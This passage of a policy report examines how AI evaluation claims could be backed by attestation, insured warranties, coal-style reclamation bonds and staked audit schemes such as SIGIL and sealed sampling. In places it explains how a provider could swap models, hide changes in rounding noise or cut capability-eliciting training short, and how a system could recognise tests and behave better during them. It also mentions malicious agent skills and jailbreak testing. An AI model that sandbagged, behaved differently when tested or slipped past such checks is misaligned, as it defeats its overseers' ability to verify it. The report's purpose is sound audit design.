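The attestation also doesn't show that customers get the model that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues include a third protocol for this, in which the enclave attaches an attestation to each answer and the user checks that the model's hash matches the audited one. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock lets customers verify answers this way. South and colleagues propose that a customer who doubts an answer could challenge the provider to prove that the audited model produced it.

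Jin and colleagues describe a cheaper check that also works for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. The provider runs the model on ordinary chips at nearly normal speed. During the run, it divides the computation into blocks and sends the customer hashes of the values at the edge of each block. Later the customer picks some blocks at random, and an enclave recomputes only those and compares the results. The enclave never has to hold the whole model, and the provider must commit to its record before it knows which blocks the customer will check.

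When the researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model, the record-keeping added 11% to 28% to the training time, depending on block size. Checking one block took 30 seconds to two minutes. Storage was the larger burden, at 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

Random checks of this kind have a detection rate that anyone can calculate, which is rare for evaluation claims. Suppose a provider uses a cheaper model for one answer in ten, and a customer checks a block from each of ten random answers. The chance of catching at least one substitution is

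1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If the substitution were worth $100 million and the provider lost that gain when caught, a bond of about $54 million would be enough to deter the provider. A provider that swapped the model for only one answer in 1,000 would escape detection in the same ten checks 99% of the time.

The check on answers is also limited because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the enclave must accept small mismatches. In bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, the mismatches were large enough for an attacker to hide changes among them. Using float32, a more precise format, made the mismatches at least a thousand times smaller, but it takes twice as much memory per number.

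The fine-tuning check could help verify claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. An auditor may ask a developer to train the model further on a dangerous task, to find out whether a little training brings out the ability. A developer that hopes the model will fail has a reason to stop the training early or use poor data. With committed records, the auditor could check a few blocks and confirm that the developer had used the agreed data and settings.

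## Insured performance warranties: Armilla and Munich Re

An attested score describes one test, but most customers want to know how well a model will work over the coming year. Some insurers will insure that performance. Someone other than the seller tests the model, the parties agree on a threshold, and the insurer pays if performance in use falls below it. This is the closest product on sale to a bonded evaluation claim, although most of the money at risk is the insurer's, not that of the company making the claim.

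Armilla, a Canadian company that tests AI models, designed an insured performance warranty during a 2023 start-up programme run by the Lloyd's insurance market (Lloyd's, *Armilla AI*). The original version, which Armilla launched that autumn, refunded the customer's licence fee if a product missed its targets (Armilla, 2023). For example, a bank that had paid $200,000 for a model and lost $5 million through the model's mistakes would have recovered only $200,000. Armilla's later warranty for a lending model promises more.

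### MKIII's loan model

MKIII sells American credit unions a model that predicts which borrowers will default. It uses more than 4,000 variables about each borrower, and MKIII trained it on over five million past loans. Armilla (2025) announced in November that it had tested the model's performance, fairness and robustness, including its accuracy for different kinds of borrowers, and had issued a warranty. The warranty compensates for verified losses if accuracy falls below thresholds that Armilla has verified.

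Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that assesses risks and issues policies on behalf of insurers, who carry the risk. It names Chaucer, Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Axis Capital as partners but does not say which of them back MKIII. Insurers would presumably drop an agent whose inadequate testing kept causing them losses, so Armilla, unlike a verifier paid a flat fee, has this reason to test thoroughly.

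The announcement doesn't specify the metric, the threshold, the measurement period or the maximum payout. "Accuracy" is especially vague for a lending model. If 4% of borrowers default, a model that predicts everyone will repay is 96% accurate but useless. The lenders can presumably read the terms in their contracts, but an outsider can't tell whether MKIII has promised something difficult. Accuracy is also hard to measure, because a borrower may take a year or more to default and nobody finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

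Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), also covers this model. Munich Re's *Case Study*, dated August 2025, describes a policy that reimburses MKIII for losses from inaccurate predictions, with an insurer in the Munich Re group carrying the risk. Under this policy, the insurer pays the seller, which has to compensate its customers. When Instnt and MarkIII (2026) announced a partnership the following February, they credited the performance guarantee to Munich Re and did not mention Armilla. It is unclear whether the two covers were in force at the same time or one replaced the other.

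The February announcement also said lenders could move the risk of default entirely off their balance sheets, with Instnt covering losses from identity fraud. This is a much broader promise than a guarantee of accuracy. If the model predicts that 4% of a group will default and 4% do, its prediction was accurate, and a policy against inaccurate predictions gives the insurer no reason to pay for the defaulted loans.

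### Eight years of aiSure

Munich Re wrote its first policy on an AI model in 2018, for a fraud detection system, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The cover, now called aiSure, "found few takers" at first, Banham (2022) reported in *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market*. Business improved enough for Munich Re to set up a dedicated team in 2021.

aiSure can back a seller's guarantee to its customers, cover a company's own losses from a model it uses, or pay for lawsuits over matters such as discrimination. The backing for sellers' guarantees is the part that resembles a bonded claim. Munich Re's *aiSure* gives the example of Barkr, which uses AI to value luxury goods that borrowers offer as security for loans. Barkr promises to pay the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers what Barkr owes under that promise.

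The insurer Mosaic now offers aiSure cover of up to €15 million. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram of Mosaic gave examples of performance thresholds: a quality-control system that detects 95% of defects, a fraud detector that catches 98% of fraudulent transactions, or a property valuation within 10% of the sale price. The policy states the threshold, and the parties compare predictions with real outcomes. According to Reinsurance News, this lets insurers settle claims from performance data without a long investigation.

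Some triggers are less mechanical. In another of Munich Re's examples, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This standard is sensible for a bank deciding whether to replace people, but somebody has to judge what a human would have done.

There appears to be no public record of how many of these policies Munich Re or Armilla has sold, or of any payout. Bertram said the product already had claims experience, which suggests that Munich Re has dealt with some claims, but he gave no figures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026), the broadest survey of the market, compares 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat, but it records what insurers advertise, not what they pay out. Only the insurers have the eight years of claims data that would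 be the best available evidence on whether a test before sale predicts performance afterwards.

### Pricing the chance of a shortfall

Munich Re first examines how the client gathered its data and how it trains, monitors and updates the model. It then uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short, and sets the premium accordingly. *Insuring AI*, a presentation to actuaries by Prosiegel (2023), adds that the company looks at stress tests and at how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. Michael Berger of Munich Re told Computer Weekly that the process depends on the client's cooperation and transparency.

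Singh, Sarna and colleagues, most of whom worked at Munich Re, give a method for making the estimate in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023). Suppose a developer promises that its model will value houses to within $30,000. The insurer collects 1,000 past sales that were not in the model's training data and finds that the model missed by more than $30,000 on 30 of them. The method adds one to both the number of sales and the number of misses, so the estimated chance of a miss is 31/1,001, or about 3.1%. Singh and colleagues prove that, on average, an estimate of this kind is no lower than the true chance of failure. Insurers want that guarantee because they lose money when they underestimate a risk.

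The proof allows the mix of houses to change, as long as the insurer can estimate how, but it assumes that the relationship between a house's features and its price stays the same. It therefore does not cover a market crash in which the same house sells for less. The guarantee is even weaker for models that sort cases into categories, such as fraudulent and honest transactions. Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to such models in *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms*, but could not say whether theory guarantees that its estimates err on the safe side.

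An invented example shows how an insurer calculates the price. A model assigns invoices to accounts, and the insurer finds that it gets 96% of 2,000 past invoices right. The seller promises at least 95% accuracy. At the end of the year, an accountant checks 1,000 randomly chosen invoices, and the insurer pays the customer $1 million if the model got more than 50 wrong.

If the true accuracy is 96%, the accountant should find about 40 errors, with a standard deviation of

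√(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 6.2.

The chance of 51 or more errors is about 5%, so a model that is as good as the test indicated would still fail about one year in twenty. The number of invoices checked makes a great difference:

| Invoices checked | Errors that trigger payment | Chance that a 96% accurate model fails | Chance that a 94% accurate model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 13 or more | about 20% | about 26% |
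| 1,000 | 51 or more | about 5% | about 10% |
| 4,000 | 201 or more | under 0.1% | under 0.5% |

With 1,000 invoices, bad luck alone creates a 5% chance of a $1 million payout, so a fair premium would be $50,000. But the insurer has only an estimate of the model's accuracy, and a test of 2,000 invoices leaves a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the chance of a payout to about 9% and the fair premium to about $90,000.

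Then there is drift, the tendency of a model to get worse as the world moves away from its training data. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that new suppliers and invoice formats will reduce accuracy to 94%, at which point the model would fail about 90% of the time. The overall chance of a payout is then

0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 90% ≈ 17%,

and the fair premium is about $170,000, before the insurer adds its costs and profit. About half of that comes from drift, and the 10% is the insurer's judgement, since no test on old invoices could have produced it.

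Drift is also harder for an insurer to spread across customers. If 100 companies use the invoice model and each has its own policy, bad luck will typically cause about five claims a year, totaling about $5 million. If a change in invoice formats affects every customer, about 90 will claim at once and the insurer will owe about $90 million. Leung and colleagues think the clearest new problem for AI insurance is that so many companies depend on a few large models. They found no product that advertises cover for the combined losses if one of those models fails.

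### What the cover leaves out

Insurers keep these risks manageable by limiting what they cover. The South African version of aiSure covers only non-malicious failures, according to IT-Online's *iTOO partners with Munich Re on AI performance insurance* (2026). Cyber insurance covers attacks, and professional indemnity insurance covers mistakes in model output that a person still reviews, such as a draft contract checked by a lawyer.

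The conditions are stricter for generative AI. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* requires developers to tie the evaluation to a single task and define which inputs the model will accept. The parties must also clearly define what counts as a hallucination or harmful answer, and the tests should cover the whole range of inputs or a representative sample. When a product relies on another company's model, an update to that model can suddenly change the product's performance. Munich Re may then adjust the threshold or the fee, or pause the cover if it detects or expects a significant decline. An insurer without this power might refuse to offer cover, but its use can leave the customer unprotected just when the model is getting worse.

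An insured warranty also does little to deter dishonest sellers. The insurer covers most of the loss from a false performance claim, while the seller pays only its agreed share and probably a higher premium next time. Leung and colleagues note that business liability policies normally exclude deliberate misrepresentation. If a warranty policy does too, a customer whose seller faked the test data may have to recover its losses from the seller, which may be a small start-up.

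### Easy metrics and flattering tests

Sellers prefer promises that sound impressive and are easy to keep. Overall accuracy is as poor a promise for a fraud detector as for a lending model, because fraud is rare. A promise to catch 98% of frauds is much better, but a seller could keep it by flagging every transaction, which would make the customer's business impossible. Armilla's first announced client, BUDDI AI, whose software assigns billing codes to patients' charts, made a promise that is harder to game. It guaranteed hospitals that it would code more than 70% of charts a month at 95% accuracy. Without the 70% threshold, BUDDI AI could have coded only the easy charts and left the rest to people.

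The choice of metric can decide the result even when nobody is trying to cheat. *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be* (2026) tests a credit-scoring model on real German loan data and finds that it meets a profit target but falls short of an operating target. *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation* describes a lender whose default rate doubles from 2% to 4% in a mild recession while its model ranks borrowers by risk as well as ever, so a warranty on the ranking would not pay out.

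Insurers have a strong reason to reject test data that makes a model look better than it is, because they set the premium from the test and pay claims based on the model's performance in use. If the invoice seller had supplied only neatly typed invoices for the test, the insurer would have set the premium too low and paid out more often than it expected. Emerj reports that Munich Re checks how clients label their data and whether the labelling stays stable over the model's life. Labelling also matters after the sale, because a customer that decides which answers were wrong can mark correct ones as wrong to get a payout.

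Insurers have less reason to resist an easy metric, because they rarely have to pay on a promise that the model can hardly break. If the invoice seller promised only 90% accuracy, a model with 96% accuracy would almost never fail. The insurer would still have some reason to object, because it could charge almost nothing for the cover, and customers with uncompensated losses would stop valuing the warranty. But the customer has the most to lose from an easy metric and has to do most to resist one. A hospital can do this because it knows which billing mistakes cost it money.

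### Why a weapons claim is different

The claim that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon lacks nearly all the features that make the invoice example insurable. An accountant can decide whether an invoice is in the right account, but experts disagree about how much help with a weapon counts as meaningful. The invoice model produces thousands of results a year, while a successful weapon might appear once or never, so the insurer would have no record of failures on which to base a price. A company that pays the wrong supplier will complain, but a person who has obtained help with a weapon will not file a claim, and the eventual victims are unlikely to be the developer's customers.

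Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to errors that are frequent and individually small. The product also relies on testing a representative sample of inputs. A random sample of ordinary requests will almost certainly miss the input that matters for a dangerous ability, which is the one a determined person finds after many attempts.

Insurers can come closer with claims about safeguards. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* gives the anonymous example of an AI assistant for a bank's financial advisers, whose warranty backed its resistance to jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Munich Re suggests pricing the risk of privacy leaks by simulating many attacks and counting how many succeed, and says it could insure generative models against producing harmful content. The count covers only attacks the testers thought of, so an insurer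 that priced a policy this way would be exposed to any new technique that worked better. This is the old problem of elicitation, although here the insurer would pay for what the testers missed.

Even a well-measured safeguard would not support the claim about weapons. Prosiegel describes the cover as insurance against "errors above expectation", so the customer tolerates a normal number of errors and the insurer pays only for the excess. If a warranty promised that a model would refuse 99.9% of requests for help with weapons, the model could answer 1,000 out of a million such requests and the insurer would owe nothing.

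## Bonds that are forfeited: coal mine reclamation in the United States

A company that posts a forfeitable bond can lose its own money if it breaks its promise, whereas under an insured performance warranty the insurer carries most of the risk. The United States has required such bonds from coal companies since the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, so there are nearly fifty years of experience to learn from. The companies promise to reclaim the land they mine, which means restoring its shape, replanting it and meeting standards for the water that flows off it.

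Before the Act, many operators abandoned their mines without reclaiming the land. According to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a federal programme had spent about $3.9 billion by 2017 cleaning up mines abandoned before 1977, and more than $10 billion of work remained.

### From permit to release

A company cannot get a mining permit until it has posted a bond. The regulator, usually a state agency that the federal Office of Surface Mining supervises, sets the amount. Under the U.S. Code's *Performance bonds* section, the bond must be at least $10,000 per permit and large enough for the regulator to finish the reclamation if the operator doesn't. The regulator considers the terrain, geology, water and how hard it will be to regrow plants. The operator adds to the bond as it mines new land, and the regulator must adjust the bond when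 the expected cost of reclamation changes.

Basing the bond on the regulator's costs makes sense. An unreclaimed mine is almost impossible to hide, so by the deterrence condition the bond only needs to be slightly larger than the operator's own cost of reclamation. The regulator's cost should be larger, because the regulator would have to bring in machinery that the operator already has on site. If the job would cost the operator $8 million and the regulator $10 million, the operator can spend $8 million to get back a $10 million bond.

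Regulators held $10.2 billion in bonds in 2017, in three forms:

| Form | Source of the money if the operator defaults | Amount held in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A surety company, which charges the operator a fee | $7.8 billion |
| Collateral bond | Cash, securities, letters of credit or property that the operator has pledged | $1.2 billion |
| Self-bond | The operator itself | $1.2 billion |

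A surety has to judge whether the operator is likely to default, much as a lender does. Sureties usually require the operator to repay anything they pay out, so the operator bears the loss as long as it has money. If the operator defaults, the surety must pay the regulator or, if the regulator allows it, carry out the reclamation itself.

Six states also run alternatives such as bond pools. In most of these, an operator can post a bond for less than the full cost of reclamation but pays into a shared fund, generally through a fee on each ton of coal. A pool can cover occasional defaults, but a slump that bankrupted many operators at once could empty it.

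Inspectors must visit each active mine about once a month and inspect it completely every quarter. If they find something that makes reclamation more expensive, the regulator can ask for a larger bond. In Tennessee, for example, an inspector found that an operator had left a regraded slope too steep, and the federal office decided the operator needed to post another $272,000.

The operator gets its money back in stages, which the U.S. Code's *Release of performance bonds or deposits* section sets out:

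1. The regulator may release 60% once the operator has filled in the pit, regraded the land and controlled the drainage.
2. It may release more once plants are established, but must keep enough to pay someone else to replant. It releases nothing at this stage while the land is still washing too much sediment into streams.
3. It may release the rest when the operator has met every requirement and the plants have done well for five years, or ten in dry areas.

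The operator has to advertise each request for bond release in a local newspaper for four weeks and write to its neighbours and the local water companies. The regulator inspects the site within 30 days. Neighbours whom the release might harm can object and get a public hearing.

Releasing the money in stages gives the operator cash to continue the work, but it leaves less to pay for problems discovered late. If polluted water appears after the first release on a $10 million bond, the regulator has only $4 million left unless it can get more from the operator.

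If an operator doesn't finish reclaiming a mine, the regulator collects the bond and uses it for the remaining work. Operators forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016, mostly in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. Outside bond pools, the money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%. Regulators had not yet worked out the cost in the remaining 26%. The bond was enough in about 70% of the cases with a known result, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) did not ask how large the shortfalls were.

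Some bonds fell short because the operator had departed from its mining plan or because mining had caused water pollution that nobody had allowed for. Regulators also made mistakes in their calculations. In a 2010 review of 23 states, federal officials could not tell whether the bond was adequate for at least one permit in each of ten states. Kentucky's calculations had left out the cost of moving equipment to and from the site, one of the main reasons a regulator's costs should exceed the operator's. Kentucky raised its minimum bonds only after the federal office began to revoke the state's authority over bonds.

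### When the companies guaranteed themselves

The Act lets states accept a company's own promise to pay, called a self-bond, if the company has a history of solvency and continuous operation. Early federal rules required collateral for the full amount, according to the Office of Surface Mining's *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983). The office dropped that requirement in 1983, when it thought some companies were so sound that bankruptcy was unlikely. To qualify, a company needed an "A" credit rating, a net worth of at least $10 million, or US fixed assets of at least $20 million, and had to meet other conditions. Its self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

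Three of the largest US coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016, with about $2 billion in self-bonds between them. A self-bond is backed only by the company's own finances, so it loses its value when the regulator is most likely to need it. In bankruptcy, the state has to seek payment alongside other creditors and may recover only part of the money or none.

Wyoming's experience shows how hard it is to enforce a self-bond, which is a company's own promise to pay for reclamation. In 2015 the state decided that one operator no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the company went bankrupt without doing so. Federal rules required it to find another form of bond or stop mining and reclaim the land, but stopping would have cut off the income it needed to pay for reclamation. Wyoming let it keep mining without a valid bond. In return,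 the state got a claim to $61 million, about 15% of the original bond, ahead of other creditors if the company was liquidated.

About 17 months after the state's order, the company replaced its self-bond as part of its bankruptcy settlement. The Interior Department reported in October 2017 that all three bankrupt companies had replaced their self-bonds or would do so. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’* reported that the national total of self-bonds fell from $3.86 billion in mid-2016 to nearly $1 billion by 2018. Taxpayers avoided the worst losses because these companies wanted to keep mining and needed proper bonds to do it, a reason that a company closing for good would not have had.

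The eligibility rules gave regulators little warning of financial trouble. Companies submitted past financial results, which could look healthy even after their prospects had worsened. A subsidiary could qualify on its own assets while its parent company was failing, and the parent could then draw on those assets. State regulators also might not know about a company's self-bonds in other states, so they could not reliably enforce the 25% limit.

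GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds for coal mines. Coal mining was the only energy or mining activity, among those whose federal rules GAO had reviewed, that still allowed them. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, had banned self-bonds in 2001 for mines producing metals such as gold and copper, also after bankruptcies.

Congress has not followed the recommendation. In April 2024, a member introduced a bill to abolish self-bonds, but it never got beyond its first committee. As of February 2026, GAO could find no such bill in the current Congress. In August 2016, the Office of Surface Mining advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds, but it later withdrew that advice. Some states have acted on their own, including Virginia, which no longer accepts self-bonds.

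Surety companies can fail too. After one surety became insolvent, Alabama collected only $127,000 of the $760,000 the surety had guaranteed. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond, also because of a surety's insolvency. These sums are small compared with the $7.8 billion in surety bonds, and GAO considers the risk from sureties low to moderate. A regulator that accepts a surety bond must monitor the surety's finances, but these are usually easier to judge than a struggling mining company's.

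### Mines that nobody declares abandoned

An operator can also avoid both reclamation and forfeiture by leaving a mine idle. A GAO study released in November 2026 found that 56% of the country's 5,247 permitted coal operations had produced no coal since 2000 (Romero, *Coal mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages, watchdog says*). Some of these may already be well into reclamation, but hundreds of long-idle sites remain unreclaimed. *Hundreds of nonoperating Appalachian coal mines sit uncleaned* (Ward, 2026) describes the problem in Appalachia.

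The bond may give operators little reason to reclaim land quickly. Suppose reclamation would cost $10 million, the surety charges 2% a year, and the operator pays 8% interest on its debts. Each year of delay costs the operator $200,000 in fees but saves it $800,000 in interest, a net gain of $600,000 as long as the regulator doesn't declare the bond forfeit. Anyone can see that the land is still bare, but the regulator has to decide when a pause in mining has become a default, and an operator can say it plans to start again when coal prices rise.

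The federal office does not measure how long mines go unreclaimed after they stop producing. Its staff fell from 408 in 2024 to 265 in May 2026, and it has not published its required annual report since 2020. A new federal rule, described in the National Law Review's *OSM Finalizes Oversight Rules to Closely Resemble 2020 Version* (2026), also gives states more control over alleged violations. The office must notify a state and give it a chance to correct a problem before stepping in. This avoids duplicated work but makes the scheme more dependent on state regulators, some of whom set bonds too low in the past.

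### The economists' case for bonds, and its limits

The best argument for a bond is that the money is set aside before anything goes wrong. Boyd, in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, points out that polluters often fail to meet their legal obligations. A right to sue a company is worth little if it has gone bankrupt, dissolved itself or abandoned the site by the time payment is due.

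A bond also shifts the burden of proof to the company. In an ordinary lawsuit, the victim has to show that the company caused harm. In *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, Costanza and Perrings propose that a company deposit money in advance and recover it only by showing that it did no damage. Coal operators similarly have to show that they have reclaimed the land to recover their bonds. If the evidence is unclear, the regulator keeps the bond, so the operator has a reason to produce better evidence.

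Perrings (1989), in *Environmental bonds and environmental research in innovative activities*, proposed bonds for activities with no precedent. A company has little reason to look for unexpected harm from a new product, and no market can price harm that nobody has foreseen. These problems make bonds attractive for new technologies, but somebody has to set the amount without knowing what the harm would cost. Coal regulators can set an amount much more easily because they know how to reclaim a mine.

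*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy 1991, published in a journal in 1993) draws on research about bonds that workers post with their employers. A worker caught shirking loses the bond, so a dishonest employer can profit by accusing a diligent worker of shirking. The authority that holds an environmental bond may face the same temptation, which Govindasamy calls "government moral hazard" in *Environmental pollution control under alternative incentive structures*.

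Under the coal scheme, regulators gain little from seizing a bond unfairly, because they would have to spend about as much on reclamation as they collected. A regulator that refuses to release a bond must also give its reasons in writing and offer a hearing. Wyoming may have erred the other way when it was reluctant to enforce a bond against a company it wanted to keep in business. The holder of a bond can be too lenient as well as too harsh, and leniency is more likely when the holder depends on the company for jobs or tax revenue.

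Shogren and colleagues identify a lack of cash as another limit. A company that had to deposit $411 million for decades could not spend it on anything else, and many smaller companies could never raise their share. Govindasamy considers this a major obstacle to using bonds against pollution from farms. Surety bonds ease the problem by replacing a large deposit with an annual fee, but only if a surety is willing to take the risk. The Congressional Budget Office's *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands* (2003) describes a shrinking supply of surety bonds for reclamation. Self-bonds require neither a deposit nor a surety, but they remove most of the protection.

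The paper's remaining limit is that the law restricts such contracts. US courts, for example, generally refuse to enforce an agreed payment that punishes a party rather than reasonably estimating the other side's loss. This matters most when violations are hard to detect, because an effective bond may then have to be many times larger than the harm. Coal bonds largely avoid this problem because Congress requires them and their amount is the estimated cost of reclamation.

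### Slopes, trees and polluted water

The scheme works badly for water pollution that needs decades of treatment. Regulators cannot approve a mine they expect to cause such pollution, so the original bond doesn't cover treatment. If the pollution appears anyway, the regulator must ask for more money, often late in the mine's life when the operator has little income left. Nobody knows how long the treatment will last or what it will cost, and sureties prefer shorter, well-defined obligations. Pennsylvania lets operators set up trust funds for treatment, and West Virginia pays for treatment at forfeited sites mainly through a tax on coal.

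Bonds work much better for reshaping and replanting land, partly because the operator's promise is specific and its results are visible. In West Virginia, an operator returning land to forest must plant at least 500 trees or other woody plants per acre, which both the operator and the regulator can count. It must use at least five species of tree, including at least three of the more valuable hardwoods, such as oak, ash or maple.

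Regulators can also estimate the cost of repair well enough to set the bond, based on how much earth a contractor would have to move and the price of fuel and machinery. Wyoming cut one mine's bond by almost $35 million in 2017 because fuel had become much cheaper and the mine could share equipment with a neighbour.

Finally, an inspector can visit the site and check whether the operator has done the work. Reclamation takes years, so there is usually time to correct a mistake before the regulator returns the whole bond. If an operator disputes a finding that its slope is too steep, someone can measure the slope again.

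## Deposits on evaluation claims: designs from research

No frontier AI developer appears to have posted a bond or put money in escrow to back an evaluation claim. The idea exists only in research papers, and most of those papers deal with something slightly different.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI agents deposit computing time and lose it if they break a contract, but leaves the detailed design to future work. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) specifies an escrow that pays people for finding software bugs and allows 24 hours for challenges, though the escrow had not been built when the paper appeared. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a testing platform, PeerBench, whose participants lose collateral if they submit malicious tests. A bonded evaluation claim would put the developer's money at risk rather than the testers'.

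### Auditors who can lose a deposit

The most detailed of these schemes is SIGIL. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents it for "skills", add-on packages of written instructions and software tools that AI agents load. A skill can hide instructions to steal passwords or files. Shen and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 skills from one marketplace that found security problems in 37% of them.

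A SIGIL audit works like this:

1. A developer submits a skill, and the system records its hash so that nobody can change the skill after the audit.
2. At least five auditors each put down a deposit to take the job.
3. Each auditor examines the skill by any method and signs a verdict of safe or unsafe, or abstains.
4. The system weights the votes by each auditor's reputation. The skill passes if "safe" gets at least 60% of the weight.
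5. Auditors who voted with the result collect a fee. Those who voted against it forfeit twice the base fee.
6. If a later audit finds that an approved skill was malicious, the auditors who approved it forfeit the same amount. The person who exposed the skill gets 30% of that money, the auditors who had voted against it share 40%, and the system's treasury keeps the rest.

Shen and colleagues use a payoff table to argue that honest auditing is the best strategy. Let R be the auditor's fee, S the forfeited deposit, K a bribe, U what the developer earns from an approved skill, and C the cost of submitting it:

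| | Auditor votes truthfully | Auditor votes falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless skill | Developer U − C, auditor R | Developer U − C, auditor −S |
| Malicious skill | Developer −C, auditor R | Developer −C − K, auditor K − S |

If the bribe is smaller than the deposit, the auditor always does better by telling the truth, and the developer then does better by submitting a harmless skill. But the table assumes all the other auditors vote truthfully, which is why the developer gains nothing from the bribe in the bottom right corner.

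Now suppose five auditors have equal reputations and the developer bribes three of them. The three form the winning side and collect their fees, while the two honest auditors forfeit their deposits. The bribes only have to cover the risk of a later audit. If that audit overturns the verdict, the two honest auditors share 40% of three deposits, so each gets back 0.6 of the deposit it lost. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that honest dissenters may not recover all their money, and also give them extra reputation.

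In a simulation of 600 rounds, auditors started with 100 credits each. Those who always voted correctly finished with 189, and those who were right 80% of the time finished with 148. Malicious auditors who voted correctly 30% of the time lost everything, and stealthier ones who voted falsely half the time finished with 35. These results follow closely from the simulation's inputs. A correct vote earned 0.56 credits and a wrong one lost 1.12, so anyone who was right more than two-thirds of the time could expect to gain.

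In the simulation, every auditor received the full fee, which SIGIL gives only to auditors with the highest reputation. Newcomers get a tenth of that fee but risk the same deposit, so they would have to be right more than 95% of the time to break even. The best single scanning tool that Shen and colleagues tested was right 96% of the time.

Low starting reputations help against collusion. In a simulation where malicious newcomers made up 40% of the auditors, a panel of five approved a malicious skill less than 1% of the time. The rate rose to about 8% when newcomers started with 40% of the maximum reputation instead of 10%. SIGIL assumes that honest auditors always hold most of the voting weight.

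Shen and colleagues also report that a committee judged 1,079 real skills with 97.6% accuracy, but its judgments came from a fixed vote among six scanning tools, with no money at stake. Nobody has yet shown that deposits make real auditors more careful.

The majority rule would be harmful when the claim is that a model can't do something. If four evaluators fail to get a working cyberattack out of a model and a fifth succeeds, the fifth is right, but SIGIL would take their deposit. PeerBench has the same weakness because it penalises participants who systematically disagree with the consensus. For bonds on claims of inability, one reproducible demonstration should outweigh any number of failed attempts.

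### Declared error rates and sealed outcomes

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a design in which the claimant puts its own money at risk. A company that uses an AI system declares what mix of tasks the system will handle and promises that it will fail on fewer than, say, 5% of them. The promise covers one exact configuration and expires after a set number of tasks. The company also names a fallback, such as human staff, that takes over if failures rise.

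An auditor checks 400 tasks and certifies the claim if the system fails at most 11. A system whose true failure rate is at or above the 5% limit then has at most a 2.5% chance of being certified.

A company could cheat by declaring an easier mix of tasks than its system really handles. Suppose the system fails on 2% of routine tasks and 12% of hard ones, and 40% of its real work is hard, so its true failure rate is 6%. If the company declares that only 10% of the work is hard, the auditor tests that mix and the apparent failure rate falls to 3%. The chance of passing then rises from well under 1% to about 46%. If a certificate is worth $10 million, the false declaration increases the company's expected gain by about $4.6 million.

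deVadoss has the regulator compare the declaration with the system's actual traffic and charge a penalty based on a scoring rule, a formula that makes an accurate forecast the cheapest one. The expected extra cost of a false declaration is

λ × (sum of squared gaps between declared and true shares),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Both gaps here are 0.3, so the sum is 0.18. With λ at $50 million, the lie costs $9 million and doesn't pay. At $20 million it costs $3.6 million and does.

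Because the formula squares the gaps, a very small lie costs almost nothing. deVadoss proves that, under mild conditions, no finite penalty makes a company perfectly truthful, though a larger one limits how many failures it can hide. As written, the rule also charges honest companies. In this example, the honest declaration would cost $24 million at the higher penalty, more than the certificate is worth. A regulator could refund that part of the charge without weakening the incentive, because that part depends only on the true mix.

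A system may also recognise a test and behave better during it. deVadoss therefore proposes auditing a sample of the system's real work. Before the system starts, the auditor randomly picks which future tasks will count and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list. An independent party judges the outcomes afterwards. The system can't tell which tasks are on the list, so it has no reason to treat them differently.

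All the evidence comes from five simulated studies, with no real AI system involved:

- With no penalty for a false mix, companies whose systems exceeded the 5% limit still won certificates 46% of the time. With λ at ten times the certificate's value, the rate fell to 0.2%.
- A system with a true failure rate of 6% that recognised every test, and failed 60% less often on tests, won a certificate 74% of the time. Sealed sampling cut this to 0.2%.
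- Repeated applications created a trade-off. Tightening the standard after each application kept false certificates rare but approved only 21% of acceptable systems. Applying the same standard each time approved 94%, but in 23% of the simulated histories at least one borderline system that should have failed got through.
- When 1% of the tasks belonged to a group on which the system failed 15% of the time, an audit of 400 tasks still approved it 85% of the time. A guarantee for that group alone needed 31,200 audited tasks.
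- Counting only the AI's failures made a switch to human staff look like an improvement even when the staff cost more than the failures they prevented.

This method is poorly suited to dangerous abilities. Requests from people trying to build a weapon would make up far less than 1% of ordinary traffic, so the audit would need to grow proportionally beyond the figure of 31,200.

deVadoss leaves two attacks unanswered. A company that controls who judges the sealed outcomes can have failures marked as successes, and no statistical method prevents that. A system can also change its own mix of tasks. If it handles hard requests badly, for instance, customers may stop sending them, and the declared mix becomes wrong without anyone having lied.

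### Bigger penalties and fewer inspections

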